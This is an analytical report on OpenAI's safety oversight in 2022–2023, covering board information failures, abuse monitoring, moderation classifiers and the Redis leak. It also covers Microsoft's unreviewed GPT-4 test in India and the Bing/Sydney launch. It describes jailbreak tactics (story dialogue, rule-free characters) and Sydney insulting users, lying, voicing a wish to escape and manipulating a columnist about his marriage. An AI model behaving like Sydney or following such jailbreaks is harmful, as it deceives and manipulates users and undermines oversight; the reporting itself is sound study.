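This account comes from one man, who published it in the days after Altman's dismissal and whom OpenAI had dropped from a project he cared about. But he doesn't write like someone with a grudge. He had supported GPT-4's release, he praised much of what OpenAI did afterwards, and he also blamed the director for not bothering to try the model. His account suggests two weaknesses. The director didn't use the access she could have had, and when she wanted to check a complaint about the company, she relied on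 the company's answer. Toner said on the podcast that Altman was the board's main source of information about OpenAI, which would have made the board heavily dependent on the accuracy of his statements.

### The claim about GPT-4's features

In late 2022, Altman told the board that the Deployment Safety Board, OpenAI's joint safety committee with Microsoft, had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner checked this and learned that the committee had approved only one. The account comes from Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey's 2025 book about OpenAI, in the extract behind *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. Hagey dates it to "winter 2022", which must mean the end of the year, because GPT-4 wasn't ready at the start.

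In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation of Altman in The New Yorker, for which they interviewed more than 100 people and reviewed internal memos. Farrow described the episode in a thread on X, quoted in International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* (2026). He wrote that Altman said a safety panel had approved features in a forthcoming model, but that Toner asked for the documentation and found that "the most controversial features had not, in fact" received approval. This fits Hagey's count of one out of three, and adds that the features without approval were the ones that most needed a review.

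The two accounts may not be independent, because both may come from Toner or the documents she obtained. Altman disputes or doesn't recall several of the events in the New Yorker investigation, according to International Business Times UK, which doesn't specify whether this is one of them. Toner has said that Altman could always offer an innocuous-sounding explanation for any single incident, and several are possible here. A subordinate might have given him the wrong information. He might have mistaken an encouraging conversation for a formal decision, or expected the other two approvals to arrive within days.

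It's also unclear why the two features lacked approval. The committee might have rejected them, might not have reached a decision, or might never have received them. GPT-4's public release was still months away, so the episode isn't evidence that OpenAI shipped anything without a review.

The GPT-4 episode has more to do with safety review than the Twitter story does. Altman apparently failed to mention the ChatGPT launch to the board, but no known rule required him to, and there is no public evidence that the release needed the Deployment Safety Board's approval. For the GPT-4 features, a formal review had produced a documented result, and Altman told the nonprofit's directors the wrong one. The Deployment Safety Board could withhold approval, but only the directors could dismiss an executive who went ahead without it. Directors who believe a committee has approved a feature have no reason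 to ask more about it.

This was also a safety question that a part-time board could handle. Directors couldn't easily judge whether a feature of GPT-4 was dangerous, but they could ask for the paperwork to find out whether the committee had approved it. *OpenAI #16* (Zvi, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Farrow and Marantz include dissembling about safety requirements among the alleged deceptions that might each, in isolation, "be greeted with a shrug". That seems too generous, because even an honest mistake about safety approval would have given the board a reason to stop relying on Altman's word for it. A later allegation was that Altman had released a model without a safety review and falsely said that none was required. Asked about it, Schizer testified that a board can't accept such conduct even if the model turns out to be safe.

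Toner could catch the error only because Altman had made a specific claim. He said nothing about ChatGPT, so she had nothing to check. He also didn't mention an unreviewed Microsoft test in India during many hours of briefings. McCauley heard about it when an employee pulled her aside after a meeting. Asking for documents works when directors know which ones to ask for. To learn about launches and tests that nobody had mentioned, they would have needed regular reports from the Deployment Safety Board listing what it had approved, what it had not, and what had gone ahead without it.

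## Abuse monitoring while ChatGPT's use exploded

OpenAI's directors often didn't know what the company was launching. After ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022, the staff who handled abuse also had trouble finding out what users were doing. OpenAI already had defences against misuse, but it had developed most of them for businesses and programmers using the API and had few people to run them.

### A million users, then 100 million

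ChatGPT reached a million users in five days and 100 million within two months. The larger figure comes from Capital Brief's *From accident to US$86 billion startup* (2023), which doesn't give a source for the estimate or specify whether it counts monthly users. In November 2023, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's ChatGPT and APIs affected by 'periodic outages' after DDoS attack* (2023) reported more than 100 million weekly users. The user base may still have grown in the meantime, because a weekly count leaves out people who use the chatbot only once a month.

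OpenAI had about 300 employees at launch. Hao and Warzel described the trust and safety staff in The Atlantic as "already small" before the strain began. Intelligibberish (2026), a website's retelling of Hao's later book about OpenAI, puts the staff at "barely a dozen" people, who couldn't monitor millions of users. That number is unreliable because the retelling is second-hand and openly sarcastic about the company. If it is roughly right, OpenAI had one trust and safety employee for about every 80,000 users after five days, and one for every 8 million two months later. Keeping the original ratio would have taken about 1,200 people, four times the company's headcount at launch.

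In an interview for Big Think's *The chaos inside OpenAI*, Hao said the shortage arose because OpenAI's staff hadn't expected ChatGPT to be a big deal and so "did not in any way prepare" to support a technology with 100 million users. That is an overstatement, since the company had filters and had trained the model to refuse harmful requests. But those measures dealt with what the model said and did little to help a dozen people monitor a fast-growing number of users for abuse.

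She also described "crazy strain on the company infrastructure". Outages are an unreliable measure of that strain. OpenAI's status log for 23 February 2023, *Outage on multiple models*, records a full outage that took almost three hours to resolve, but not its cause. When ChatGPT went down repeatedly that November, OpenAI's engineers blamed traffic that looked like a denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods a service with requests to make it unavailable.

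### From a written rule to a closed account

OpenAI's usage rules prohibited some uses of its models, but such rules mostly restrain people who read them and want to keep their accounts. For everyone else, OpenAI relied first on the model itself, which it had trained with RLHF to refuse many harmful requests.

The model's refusals take no staff time, however many people use ChatGPT. But the model doesn't refuse every harmful request, so more of them succeed as use grows. Users can also share wording that worked, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed.

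The refusals relied on the Moderation API, a classifier that estimates how likely a piece of text is to belong to a forbidden category. OpenAI had offered it to developers in August 2022, describing it in *New and improved content moderation tooling* as a way to have AI systems assist with human supervision of other AI systems. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) explained how they built it in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*. Agarwal, who later worked on the ChatGPT release, was a co-author.

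The classifier scored text for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, and separately scored the worst forms of the first three, such as sexual content involving children. The harassment category wasn't ready for outside developers. None of the categories covered fraud, malware or political propaganda. This was a large gap because a chatbot that writes fluent prose can produce convincing scam emails, which contain nothing obscene or violent.

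Even within its categories, the classifier was hard to train because the worst material is rare. In a sample of user prompts, only 0.04% included self-harm and 0.017% included hateful threats. Markov and colleagues therefore picked some training examples at random, some that an earlier version of the classifier had scored highly, and some that it had scored near 50%, where it was least certain. This turned up as much as 22 times more undesired text than random sampling did.

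OpenAI then had external annotators label the samples, and its own auditors checked their work. The two groups met regularly to go over borderline cases. To find labels that were still wrong, the researchers split the data in half, trained a classifier on each half and used it to score the other. They then checked samples where the classifier disagreed with the human label. If more than 30% of those they checked were labelling mistakes, the annotators relabelled all the disagreements.

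An early version of the classifier still made errors, such as scoring the phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence, apparently because it had learned to associate the name of a group with abuse. The researchers added 69,000 constructed sentences to correct this, including insults aimed at random objects such as a blanket. On a measure of how well the classifier finds rare cases without raising false alarms, where 1 is perfect, its score for hateful content rose from 0.417 to 0.551, a solid gain that still left a lot of room for mistakes.

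ChatGPT also exposed the classifier to a new kind of text, short messages from the general public. The researchers had found that models trained on public datasets did badly on OpenAI's own traffic, which tended to be longer and to include worked examples for the language model to imitate. That traffic came from products that predated ChatGPT, so the classifier probably had some of the same trouble with ChatGPT messages until OpenAI retrained it.

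Because abuse is rare, reviewers also see far more false alarms than real cases. If 400 of a million prompts include self-harm, a classifier that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would miss 40, catch 360 and raise nearly 10,000 false alarms. (The two percentages are made up for illustration and are not OpenAI's.) A reviewer would have to read about 28 harmless messages for each one that matters. With 100 million prompts, the classifier would flag more than a million. OpenAI could have reduced the number by flagging only the prompts with the highest scores, but it would then have missed more of the real cases.

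No small team could read that many messages, so human review had to be selective. OpenAI's current help page, *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, describes a mix of automated systems and trained experts who review user reports. User reports work well when the abuse bothers the person reporting it, but badly for a fraudster's private chat with a chatbot, because the fraudster won't report it.

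Closing an account was OpenAI's last resort, and its help page now reserves bans for "egregious behavior" in very limited circumstances. Hao and Warzel reported that during ChatGPT's first year, the safety teams struggled to build an automated function to ban people who repeatedly abused it. Without one, bans presumably depended on an employee noticing the repeated abuse. But the company was moving trust and safety staff off other kinds of abuse to deal with a more urgent problem, and some employees struggled with their mental health under the strain.

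Bans matter because a refusal doesn't make a user give up. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, a threat report OpenAI published in February 2026, describes a user who asked for help planning a covert influence operation against the Japanese prime minister. The model refused, but the user later had ChatGPT edit status reports which suggested that the operation had gone ahead without its help. OpenAI's investigators could work this out only by connecting several of the user's requests, which a classifier scoring one message at a time can't do. In the winter of 2022, a dozen people would have had little time for such work.

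### Jailbreaks and patches

Jailbreaks were the most public way that ChatGPT's refusals failed. A typical jailbreak asks for the forbidden answer as dialogue in a story, or tells the model to play a character who has no rules. OpenAI warned in its launch post that ChatGPT would "sometimes respond to harmful instructions". After the launch, anyone with a free account could look for a wording that worked.

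OpenAI fixed problems as people found them. Hao told Big Think that during the red teaming of GPT-4, a tester would get the model to write malware, for example, and researchers would refine the model until it refused. The same cycle can continue after a release, with the public as testers. It works well for known prompts and perhaps for close variants, but it can't show that the model will refuse a new harmful prompt.

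In August 2023, more than eight months after ChatGPT's launch, hackers at the DEF CON security conference spent a weekend trying to get ChatGPT and other models to produce restricted content. In Semafor's *Can ChatGPT become a content moderator*, Lilian Weng, one of the researchers behind OpenAI's moderation classifier, said the company couldn't build a system that was "100% bullet-proof from the beginning". She said the hackers were finding mistakes and OpenAI would incorporate what they found.

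She is right that nobody could have listed every successful prompt in advance. But OpenAI could have known that some would work and prepared by building better tools for spotting and banning the people who used them.

### The March 2023 data leak

On Monday 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations in their own sidebars. Users posted screenshots on Reddit, and OpenAI took the chatbot offline for nearly ten hours, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says a bug leaked sensitive ChatGPT user data*. (Engadget dates the incident to Tuesday, but OpenAI's own account is more detailed and gives Monday.)

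In *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, published that week, OpenAI said its investigation had also found that the same bug might have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, who were active between 1 a.m. and 10 a.m. Pacific time. The details included names, email and payment addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of credit cards. OpenAI thought very few people's data had reached anyone else, since a subscriber would have had to open a misdirected email or a particular account page during those hours.

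The fault was in redis-py, an open-source library that ChatGPT's servers used to fetch user information from a fast temporary store. To save time, the servers reused a pool of open connections to the store. Each connection returned answers in the order the requests were sent. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the answer, the next request on that connection could receive the leftover answer. This usually produced an error, but occasionally the leftover answer had the right format and one user received another's data.

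At 1 a.m. that Monday, OpenAI made a change to its server software that accidentally caused a spike in cancelled requests. The company fixed the bug, notified the affected users and added a check that data from the store belonged to the person requesting it.

This failure didn't involve abuse or the model, so red teaming the model wouldn't have found it. It was related to growth, since the bug appeared only when the library ran with Redis Cluster, which OpenAI used to spread the load over several machines, and one of OpenAI's repairs made connection errors less likely "at extreme load". OpenAI could have tested for this privately by simulating heavy traffic and cancelling some of the requests. It was also already common practice in software to check that data belongs to a user before showing it to them.

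### Italy's order and the annulled fine

The leak helped create legal problems for ChatGPT. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an investigation on 30 March 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine*, and issued an emergency ban. It acted under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which applies to companies outside Europe that offer services to people there.

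The Garante completed its case on 2 November 2024 with a fine of €15 million, which it announced that December. *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), an analysis by the Italian law firm ADVANT Nctm, lists the alleged breaches. The Garante said that OpenAI had no legal basis for training its models on personal data, that its privacy policy was inadequate, and that it had no system for checking users' ages. It also said that OpenAI had failed to report the March leak to the authority, which is a separate duty from telling the affected users, and hadn't run an information campaign that the Garante had previously ordered. The new decision required a six-month campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online.

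The Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled the Garante's whole decision on 18 March 2026, so OpenAI owes none of this money today. The full reasoning, published on 28 May, shows that the court considered only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal, which was that the Garante had no authority to decide the case. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), written the day after the judgment, wrongly said the ruling overturned the substance of the decision.

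Under the GDPR, a company with an establishment in an EU country generally answers to that country's regulator for cross-border data processing. OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, four days after the leak, and the Irish Data Protection Commission recognised it as OpenAI's EU establishment in February 2024. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that ended before then. The court disagreed, because regulators must hand over a pending case once a company has such an establishment, even if the breaches have ended.

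The judgment therefore doesn't clear OpenAI of anything. No court has tested the allegations, and ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish regulator to take them up. A lawyer could have asked before the launch whether OpenAI checked users' ages and had a legal basis for using personal data, since neither question depended on ChatGPT reaching 100 million users.

### Which faults needed the public

Hao told Big Think that OpenAI's staff drew opposite conclusions from ChatGPT's release. Those who favoured quick releases saw people using it in imaginative ways and felt that iterative deployment had worked. Those who feared AI most saw people abusing it, and asked how OpenAI could predict ChatGPT's dangers when it had failed to predict its popularity.

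The moderation research supports the argument for public use. Markov and colleagues needed production traffic to train a decent classifier, and nobody could have collected ChatGPT traffic before ChatGPT existed. Public use also helped OpenAI learn about jailbreaks it would have struggled to find in private, because millions of people will try wordings that a few dozen testers won't.

But that argument supports releasing ChatGPT to some of the public, and it doesn't explain why OpenAI needed 100 million users so soon. Hackers at DEF CON found mistakes in a weekend. A trial with 100,000 users might have supplied most of the traffic and many of the jailbreaks, while giving the trust and safety staff a thousandth as many people to monitor. The other failures fit the simpler explanation that ChatGPT grew faster than its safeguards. The team was too small, there were no automatic bans, and private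 load testing could have caught the leak.

OpenAI's internal records, especially the red-teaming notes from November 2022, could show how far this is true. If testers had already found most of the faults that the public later complained about, then public use exposed very little, and OpenAI had launched with known problems it hadn't fixed. If most of the faults were new, the case for learning from the public would be much stronger, provided the testers had enough time to look.

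Weekly figures for abuse reports, unreviewed cases and the time it took to close an account would help show what limited OpenAI's abuse monitoring. A backlog that grew with the number of users and consisted mostly of familiar kinds of abuse would suggest a shortage of staff and tools. If reviewers kept up with the queue but continued to find kinds of abuse that no rule or classifier covered, more staff would not have been enough, because OpenAI would have had to see the abuse before it could design a defence.

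## Microsoft's investment, the test in India and the Bing chatbot

By the end of January 2023, ChatGPT had six million daily users, as many as OpenAI's computers could handle, and the company had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. Altman gave Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, these figures by text message, according to court documents reported by GeekWire, a technology news site. Microsoft could supply the computers and money to relieve the shortage. It was also about to launch a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. The chatbot ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI itself did not release until about five weeks later.

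### What Microsoft got for $10 billion

Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI in late January 2023, after negotiations that began the previous summer. GeekWire reconstructed the history from more than 200 documents, many of them from Musk v. Altman. Musk's side selected the latest batch to support his case, so it is incomplete, but the emails and texts are the companies' own.

The deal gave Microsoft a bigger financial stake in OpenAI and its future revenue, according to Piedmont Exedra's report on the trial. Schizer, the nonprofit expert paid by Musk's lawyers, testified that the nonprofit had given up significant value without properly assessing what it received in return. Microsoft's lawyer pointed out that the nonprofit's stake was now worth an estimated $200 billion.

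Microsoft also remained OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, so OpenAI's research, API and products all ran on Microsoft's computers. Microsoft had a licence to put OpenAI's models into Bing, Office, Windows and Azure, according to Dixit's *OpenAI warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* (2023).

Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, gave it a reason to want popular products early. OpenAI had capped investors' returns, but Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, wrote in 2019 that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies" and not very constraining. She expected the main return to come from Azure, which earns more as more people use OpenAI's models.

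Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board. According to an OpenAI memo from June 2019, it had approval rights over "Major Decisions" because these needed the consent of investors who had contributed a majority of the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85%. The reported list of these decisions covers changes to the company's structure, payments to investors, mergers and dissolution, but not product releases.

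The merger veto affected the charter clause about standing aside to help a careful rival that was close to AGI. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, had put that clause at the top of a list of safety demands in 2019. He then found that the deal let Microsoft block any merger, according to a New Yorker passage reproduced by Zvi. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," Amodei recalled. Amodei says Altman denied that the provision existed until Amodei read it aloud. Altman says he doesn't remember this.

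Murati testified that the goal people at OpenAI cited most in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said OpenAI needed to reach that figure to justify a further investment of as much as $10 billion. OpenAI expanded its sales and marketing team and its business for large companies. Its own revenue forecast for 2022 was less than a third of the target, so if the target was for that year, OpenAI expected to fall far short. Microsoft invested anyway, presumably because ChatGPT had made the old target seem unimportant.

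The text messages show how Microsoft could influence a launch date without a formal right to set one. In mid-January 2023, Nadella asked when OpenAI would start charging for ChatGPT. Altman said he hoped to be ready by the end of the month but could be flexible, and asked whether Nadella had a preference. "Overall getting this in place sooner is best," Nadella answered. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Plus on 1 February, after a delay that Altman put down to legal issues. The pressure was fairly gentle and concerned a subscription, not a new model. But Altman had asked his largest investor for an opinion on timing, and Nadella was very likely to want an early launch.

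### A partner with its own launch date

Microsoft's licence could put pressure on OpenAI even without any message from Microsoft. Suppose OpenAI wants another three months to test a model, but Microsoft already has the model and plans to launch a product with it next week. If Microsoft goes ahead, the public will encounter the model's faults anyway, so OpenAI's delay will protect fewer people than if both companies waited. OpenAI will still be at a commercial disadvantage, because its own product will be unreleased while another company offers the same technology. If Microsoft's launch goes well, OpenAI staff who want more testing will also struggle to justify the delay.

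OpenAI's best chance to avoid this was before it shared the model with Microsoft. By Brockman's account in 2019, OpenAI was free not to share it. But Microsoft was running exploratory tests on GPT-4 by the late summer of 2022, around the time the model finished training, according to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023). After that, OpenAI depended on Microsoft to wait. OpenAI could cut off an ordinary API customer who broke the rules, but it could hardly do that to the company that supplied all its computing.

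The two companies were also competing for the same customers, and OpenAI put pressure on Microsoft too. OpenAI told Microsoft a few weeks in advance that it was going to test ChatGPT with the public, according to Dixit's summary of a June 2023 Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI's outside directors got no advance notice. Some Microsoft employees feared that ChatGPT would "steal the new Bing's thunder", while others thought Bing could learn from how people used ChatGPT, according to the Lokmat Times's summary of the same report.

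Microsoft had its own reason to hurry, as it hoped to take search users from Google. The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird* quotes Nadella as saying he wanted people to know "that we made them dance". The remark is a clear example of acceleration risk, since Nadella openly hoped that his launch would push a rival into responding.

### The complaints from India

On 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out, a user in India named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had become rude after Gupta compared it unfavourably with a robot called Sophia. When Gupta threatened to report it, the chatbot replied, "You are alone and powerless. You are irrelevant and doomed." Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but noted that they resembled what other users saw after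 the chatbot's public launch.

A second tester, who said he had used the bot from the second week of December to the first week of January, reported that it had told him, "You are wrong, and I am right." Another forum user thought Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. According to Semafor, the customer service representative who answered didn't know what the product was and asked, "Is this regarding a Bing issue?"

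Hardly anyone noticed the thread until February 2023, when Ben Schmidt, who worked at the data company Nomic, came across it. Microsoft then said that Sydney was an old codename for a chat feature "based on earlier models" that it had begun testing in India in late 2020. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's web services, had tweeted that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later conceded that his team had missed some cases.

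The Bing test in India became an issue of safety review, not just customer service, in June 2024, when a group of current and former OpenAI employees went public with their concerns. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at the company, told The New York Times that some employees believed the test had used an unreleased version of GPT-4 (Roose, 2024). Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft didn't get the DSB's approval before the test. He also said that the DSB learned of it through reports that Bing was acting strangely, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

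Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, denied that the tests in India had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. But after the article came out, he said that "after more research" the company had discovered "a small flight" (a trial of new software on a limited number of users) in which some of Bing's results came from an early version of what became GPT-4. He added that the DSB hadn't reviewed the tests beforehand but had approved them later.

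Microsoft's first denial did some damage to the India claim's credibility. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* described the claim as Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article, noted that Microsoft denied it, and warned readers hoping for jaw-dropping allegations that they would be disappointed. A syndicated copy in the NZ Herald includes the denial but not the correction.

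Microsoft may simply have made a mistake. A press officer checking on a small trial from eighteen months earlier could easily have asked the wrong team. But even a mistake would suggest a problem with the review process, which should leave records of which tests it covered and which it missed. Microsoft needed "more research" to discover that one of its products had used a partner's unreleased model without the agreed review.

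Microsoft confirmed that an early GPT-4 reached users in India without prior review, but it is unclear whether Gupta was talking to GPT-4. The trial only "mixed in" some of GPT-4's results, and Microsoft had been testing older models under the Sydney name for two years. The replies Gupta received resemble the later outbursts, which suggests they came from the same model, but a different model with similar instructions might have produced much the same tone.

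### How a director found out

Altman didn't tell OpenAI's directors about any of this. He attended a board meeting but didn't mention the test, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*, which summarises the Wall Street Journal. After the meeting, according to the New Yorker, an employee pulled McCauley aside and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India.

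The employee's choice of word suggests that at least some people at OpenAI saw the test as a violation of the rules. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at the company, told the magazine, "It just was kind of completely ignored." In the passage Zvi reproduces, "it" could mean the required review or the fact that Microsoft had skipped it. Either would be bad, but ignoring a known violation seems worse, because by then nobody could blame haste or confusion about the rule.

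The published accounts don't establish when Altman learned of the test. If he knew by the time of that meeting, he left out something the directors needed to hear. ChatGPT's launch was arguably too small to mention, but in this case OpenAI's most important partner had bypassed the main safety check the two companies shared. Business Today's *Inside Sam Altman’s OpenAI ouster* (2025), summarising Keach Hagey's book, lists the episode among the events that hardened the independent directors against Altman.

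Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's safety staff, testified for Musk's side in May 2026 that the model used in the test did not itself present a huge risk. But she said the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, and she wanted safety processes that people followed reliably. Under questioning, she also conceded that, in her speculative opinion, OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's own company, xAI.

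Her argument seems right, even though a rude chatbot in a small trial is a minor harm and the DSB might well have approved the test if Microsoft had asked. A company can't know that a model is low-risk until someone has checked, so if people may skip the review for low-risk models, they have to guess what it would find. Approval after the fact makes this worse, because it teaches product teams that they can run the test first and get approval later.

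### The launch of the new Bing

Microsoft unveiled the new Bing on 7 February 2023 at an event where Altman spoke about the technology. The company gradually admitted people from a waiting list, and within days some of them were having very odd conversations with the chatbot.

The most famous conversation was with Roose, the New York Times columnist who later reported on the whistleblowers. Over two hours, the chatbot told him that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the confines of a search engine, and that it loved him. It also claimed that he was not happily married. Mollman (2023) reported in an earlier article that Roose came away "deeply unsettled". In conversations with other people, the chatbot insulted users, sulked, lied and claimed to have identified its enemies.

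Scott told Roose that these things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Yusuf Mehdi, who ran consumer marketing at Microsoft, similarly told Axios that month, "You have to get it out and test it with people," according to NYU Stern's *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*.

But Microsoft had already tested a version with people, and Gupta's complaint had been on the company's own forum for eleven weeks when the new Bing launched. OpenAI defended iterative deployment with the same reasoning as Mehdi. Gupta's complaint shows that the policy works only if someone at the company reads the complaints from a public trial and can postpone the next release because of them.

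In Microsoft's defence, one thread on a large forum is easy to miss. Gupta had also sworn at the chatbot and threatened it, as Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* points out, so a busy reader might have dismissed the exchange as provocation. Semafor's writer was willing to forgive executives for overlooking a few posts, but she was less forgiving about the general problem because Microsoft had been through it before. In 2016, the company had taken its Twitter chatbot Tay offline within a day because it was posting racist messages, so it should have expected the public to provoke a new chatbot.

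### Long chats and the five-turn limit

Jordi Ribas, Microsoft's head of search, blamed the length of the conversations. He wrote that very long chats "can confuse the underlying chat model" and lead to answers that are less accurate or "in a tone that we did not intend".

The way Bing worked makes this plausible. Each time a user wrote something, the system sent the model the new message, the recent conversation, the top search results and a set of standing instructions that Microsoft called the metaprompt. At the start of a chat, the instructions and search results made up most of the input. After an hour of argument, the input contained much more argument, and a model trained to continue text may well have continued arguing. Microsoft's explanation doesn't go into this much detail, so this is only a likely mechanism.

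Microsoft responded by limiting each chat to five turns, each made up of one user message and one reply, but soon began raising the limit. When users asked Bing about its feelings or about Sydney, it now said it preferred not to continue the conversation. According to Dixit, Microsoft needed several months of work before people could have long conversations again without unexpected outbursts, and Bing still often gave wrong answers.

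The limit was a sensible emergency measure, and Microsoft could introduce it quickly because it required no retraining. But it kept users away from the conditions in which the model misbehaved without changing how the model behaved in them. It also made the product worse at the one thing that distinguished it from ordinary search. This is one of the clearest cases from the period of a company accepting a worse product for the sake of safety, and Microsoft did so after the launch.

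### The safeguards Microsoft described

Microsoft tested the Bing chatbot before launching it. *The new Bing*, a Microsoft document last updated in April 2023, describes red teaming with OpenAI that began in the late summer of 2022. Testers used GPT-4 without any extra safeguards to find out what the model would do on its own. A separate group then ran many rounds of tests on the Bing chatbot before the preview opened.

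Because testers can hold only so many conversations, Microsoft also automated part of the testing. Its experts wrote templates for conversations that might produce harmful content, and a second chatbot followed them, playing the user, as it talked to Bing. GPT-4 then labelled the results, using guidelines that Microsoft had adapted from those for human reviewers and refined until GPT-4's labels mostly matched the humans' labels. Microsoft used the labels to calculate how well Bing avoided harmful content, and it repeated the measurement whenever the product changed.

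The finished product had several layers of protection. Classifiers checked users' messages and Bing's replies, and could block a reply or change the subject. The metaprompt contained instructions for how the model should behave. Bing based factual answers on search results and linked to them, although Microsoft warned that Bing could still add claims that weren't in the sources. Users had to sign in, which helped Microsoft act against people who broke its rules.

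This is a more detailed account of testing than OpenAI gave when it launched ChatGPT, but simulated conversations mostly turn up problems that the template writers had in mind. Microsoft says it measured jailbreaks, harmful content and claims that the sources didn't support. Telling a married man to doubt his marriage doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories.

The document also dates from after the trouble, so it is hard to tell how much of what it describes was working on 7 February. Microsoft writes that it learned during the preview about the problem with long chats, which it calls by the mild term "conversational drift". If Gupta's screenshots were genuine, Microsoft could have learned about at least the hostile tone the previous November.

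### OpenAI's warning

The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had warned Microsoft to go slowly. OpenAI's team, in Dixit's summary, cautioned against launching a chatbot too early on an unreleased version of GPT-4 and said it might take time to reduce the inaccurate and strange responses, but Microsoft went ahead with the launch.

If the report is accurate, OpenAI's staff predicted the failure quite precisely. But it warrants some caution, because the summaries omit who gave the warning and how forcefully. By June the story also flattered OpenAI, presenting it as the careful partner in a launch that had embarrassed Microsoft. Altman may have privately wanted a later date, but he appeared at the event in February, and executives don't usually help present a launch they think is unsafe.

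OpenAI's caution would also have suited its business, because a delay to Bing would have left ChatGPT without a rival running on a stronger model. The facts again fit both a safety motive and a business motive, although the warning was about strange answers, which Bing did go on to give.

### Pressure on OpenAI, or too little control over Microsoft

Microsoft released the chatbot in both the India test and the Bing launch, though critics often cite them as evidence that commercial pressure made OpenAI careless. Microsoft was trying to catch up with Google and had its own reasons to hurry. According to the Journal, OpenAI argued for more time. Taken alone, the decision to launch in February looks more like OpenAI failing to control Microsoft's release than OpenAI giving in to pressure.

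Commercial pressure better explains what OpenAI did afterwards. When it learned that Microsoft had skipped the review in India, OpenAI could have demanded a halt, told its directors, or made any further use of GPT-4 conditional on the DSB's approval. The published accounts mention none of these. For much of that period, OpenAI was negotiating with Microsoft for $10 billion, and it had no other cloud provider. It would take unusual resolve to discipline a partner that was paying for nearly everything. However, no document or witness has linked OpenAI's response to the negotiations, and the people involved may simply have thought a small trial wasn't worth a quarrel.

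OpenAI lacked control over Microsoft's use of GPT-4 partly because it needed money. It had granted Microsoft the licence and the exclusive cloud role in exchange for the investments that kept it going, and it had accepted a review process that evidently relied on Microsoft to report its own tests. By February 2023, it was too late for OpenAI to set the terms of that use.

Stronger evidence of direct pressure would be a message in which someone at Microsoft tied the investment to a date for Bing, or someone at OpenAI advised against making trouble until the deal had closed. The DSB's minutes from that winter would also help, by showing whether executives were at fault for overruling its objection to the Bing launch or the review itself was weak because the DSB raised no objection.

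### Whether review affected either release

The DSB did not review the India test beforehand, and its later approval came too late to change the date or what users saw. Microsoft and OpenAI had been red teaming GPT-4 for months by then, so the model wasn't wholly untested, but that work gave nobody outside the project a chance to stop the test.

The February launch probably did go through a review. Shaw said that a predecessor to the DSB had reviewed and approved Microsoft's first release of GPT-4 technology in early 2023. The same statement contained the false denial about India, which makes his claim less reliable, but Microsoft withdrew only the part about India. His reference to a predecessor is a little puzzling, since Microsoft has dated the DSB's processes to 2021. Perhaps the group had changed its name.

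There is no sign that this review delayed the launch, and OpenAI's reported warning didn't delay it either. Testing did change the product. Microsoft built classifiers and measurements specifically for Bing's chat features, and it credits its own staff and joint red teaming with OpenAI for them, not the DSB. Microsoft limited the length of chats only after users had published their conversations with Sydney.

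## GPT-4 and the months between training and release

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023 to ChatGPT Plus subscribers and to businesses that paid to use it through the API. The fullest account of the months in between is OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, in which the company wrote that it had spent six months on "safety research, risk assessment, and iteration" before the launch, partly because of acceleration risk.

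Schulman picked ChatGPT's launch date before the final round of testing. Safety work is much more likely to have delayed the release of GPT-4, but OpenAI needed at least some of the months between training and release to turn the model into a product.

### Six months or eight

Readers who discussed the system card in March 2023 quoted a sentence in which OpenAI had spent eight months on the work. The current sentence is the same except that it gives six months and has an extra footnote. In the footnote, OpenAI explains that it began some safety work even earlier, such as testing earlier checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). The footnote about forecasters was number 25 in the readers' text and is now number 26, which supports the idea that OpenAI added the extra footnote later. OpenAI apparently changed the figure and added the explanation at the same point.

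OpenAI has also revised the card in other ways. The current text discusses a problem with DALL-E 3, an image generator that OpenAI hadn't released when GPT-4 came out. Anyone citing the card for what OpenAI wrote on launch day should therefore be a little careful.

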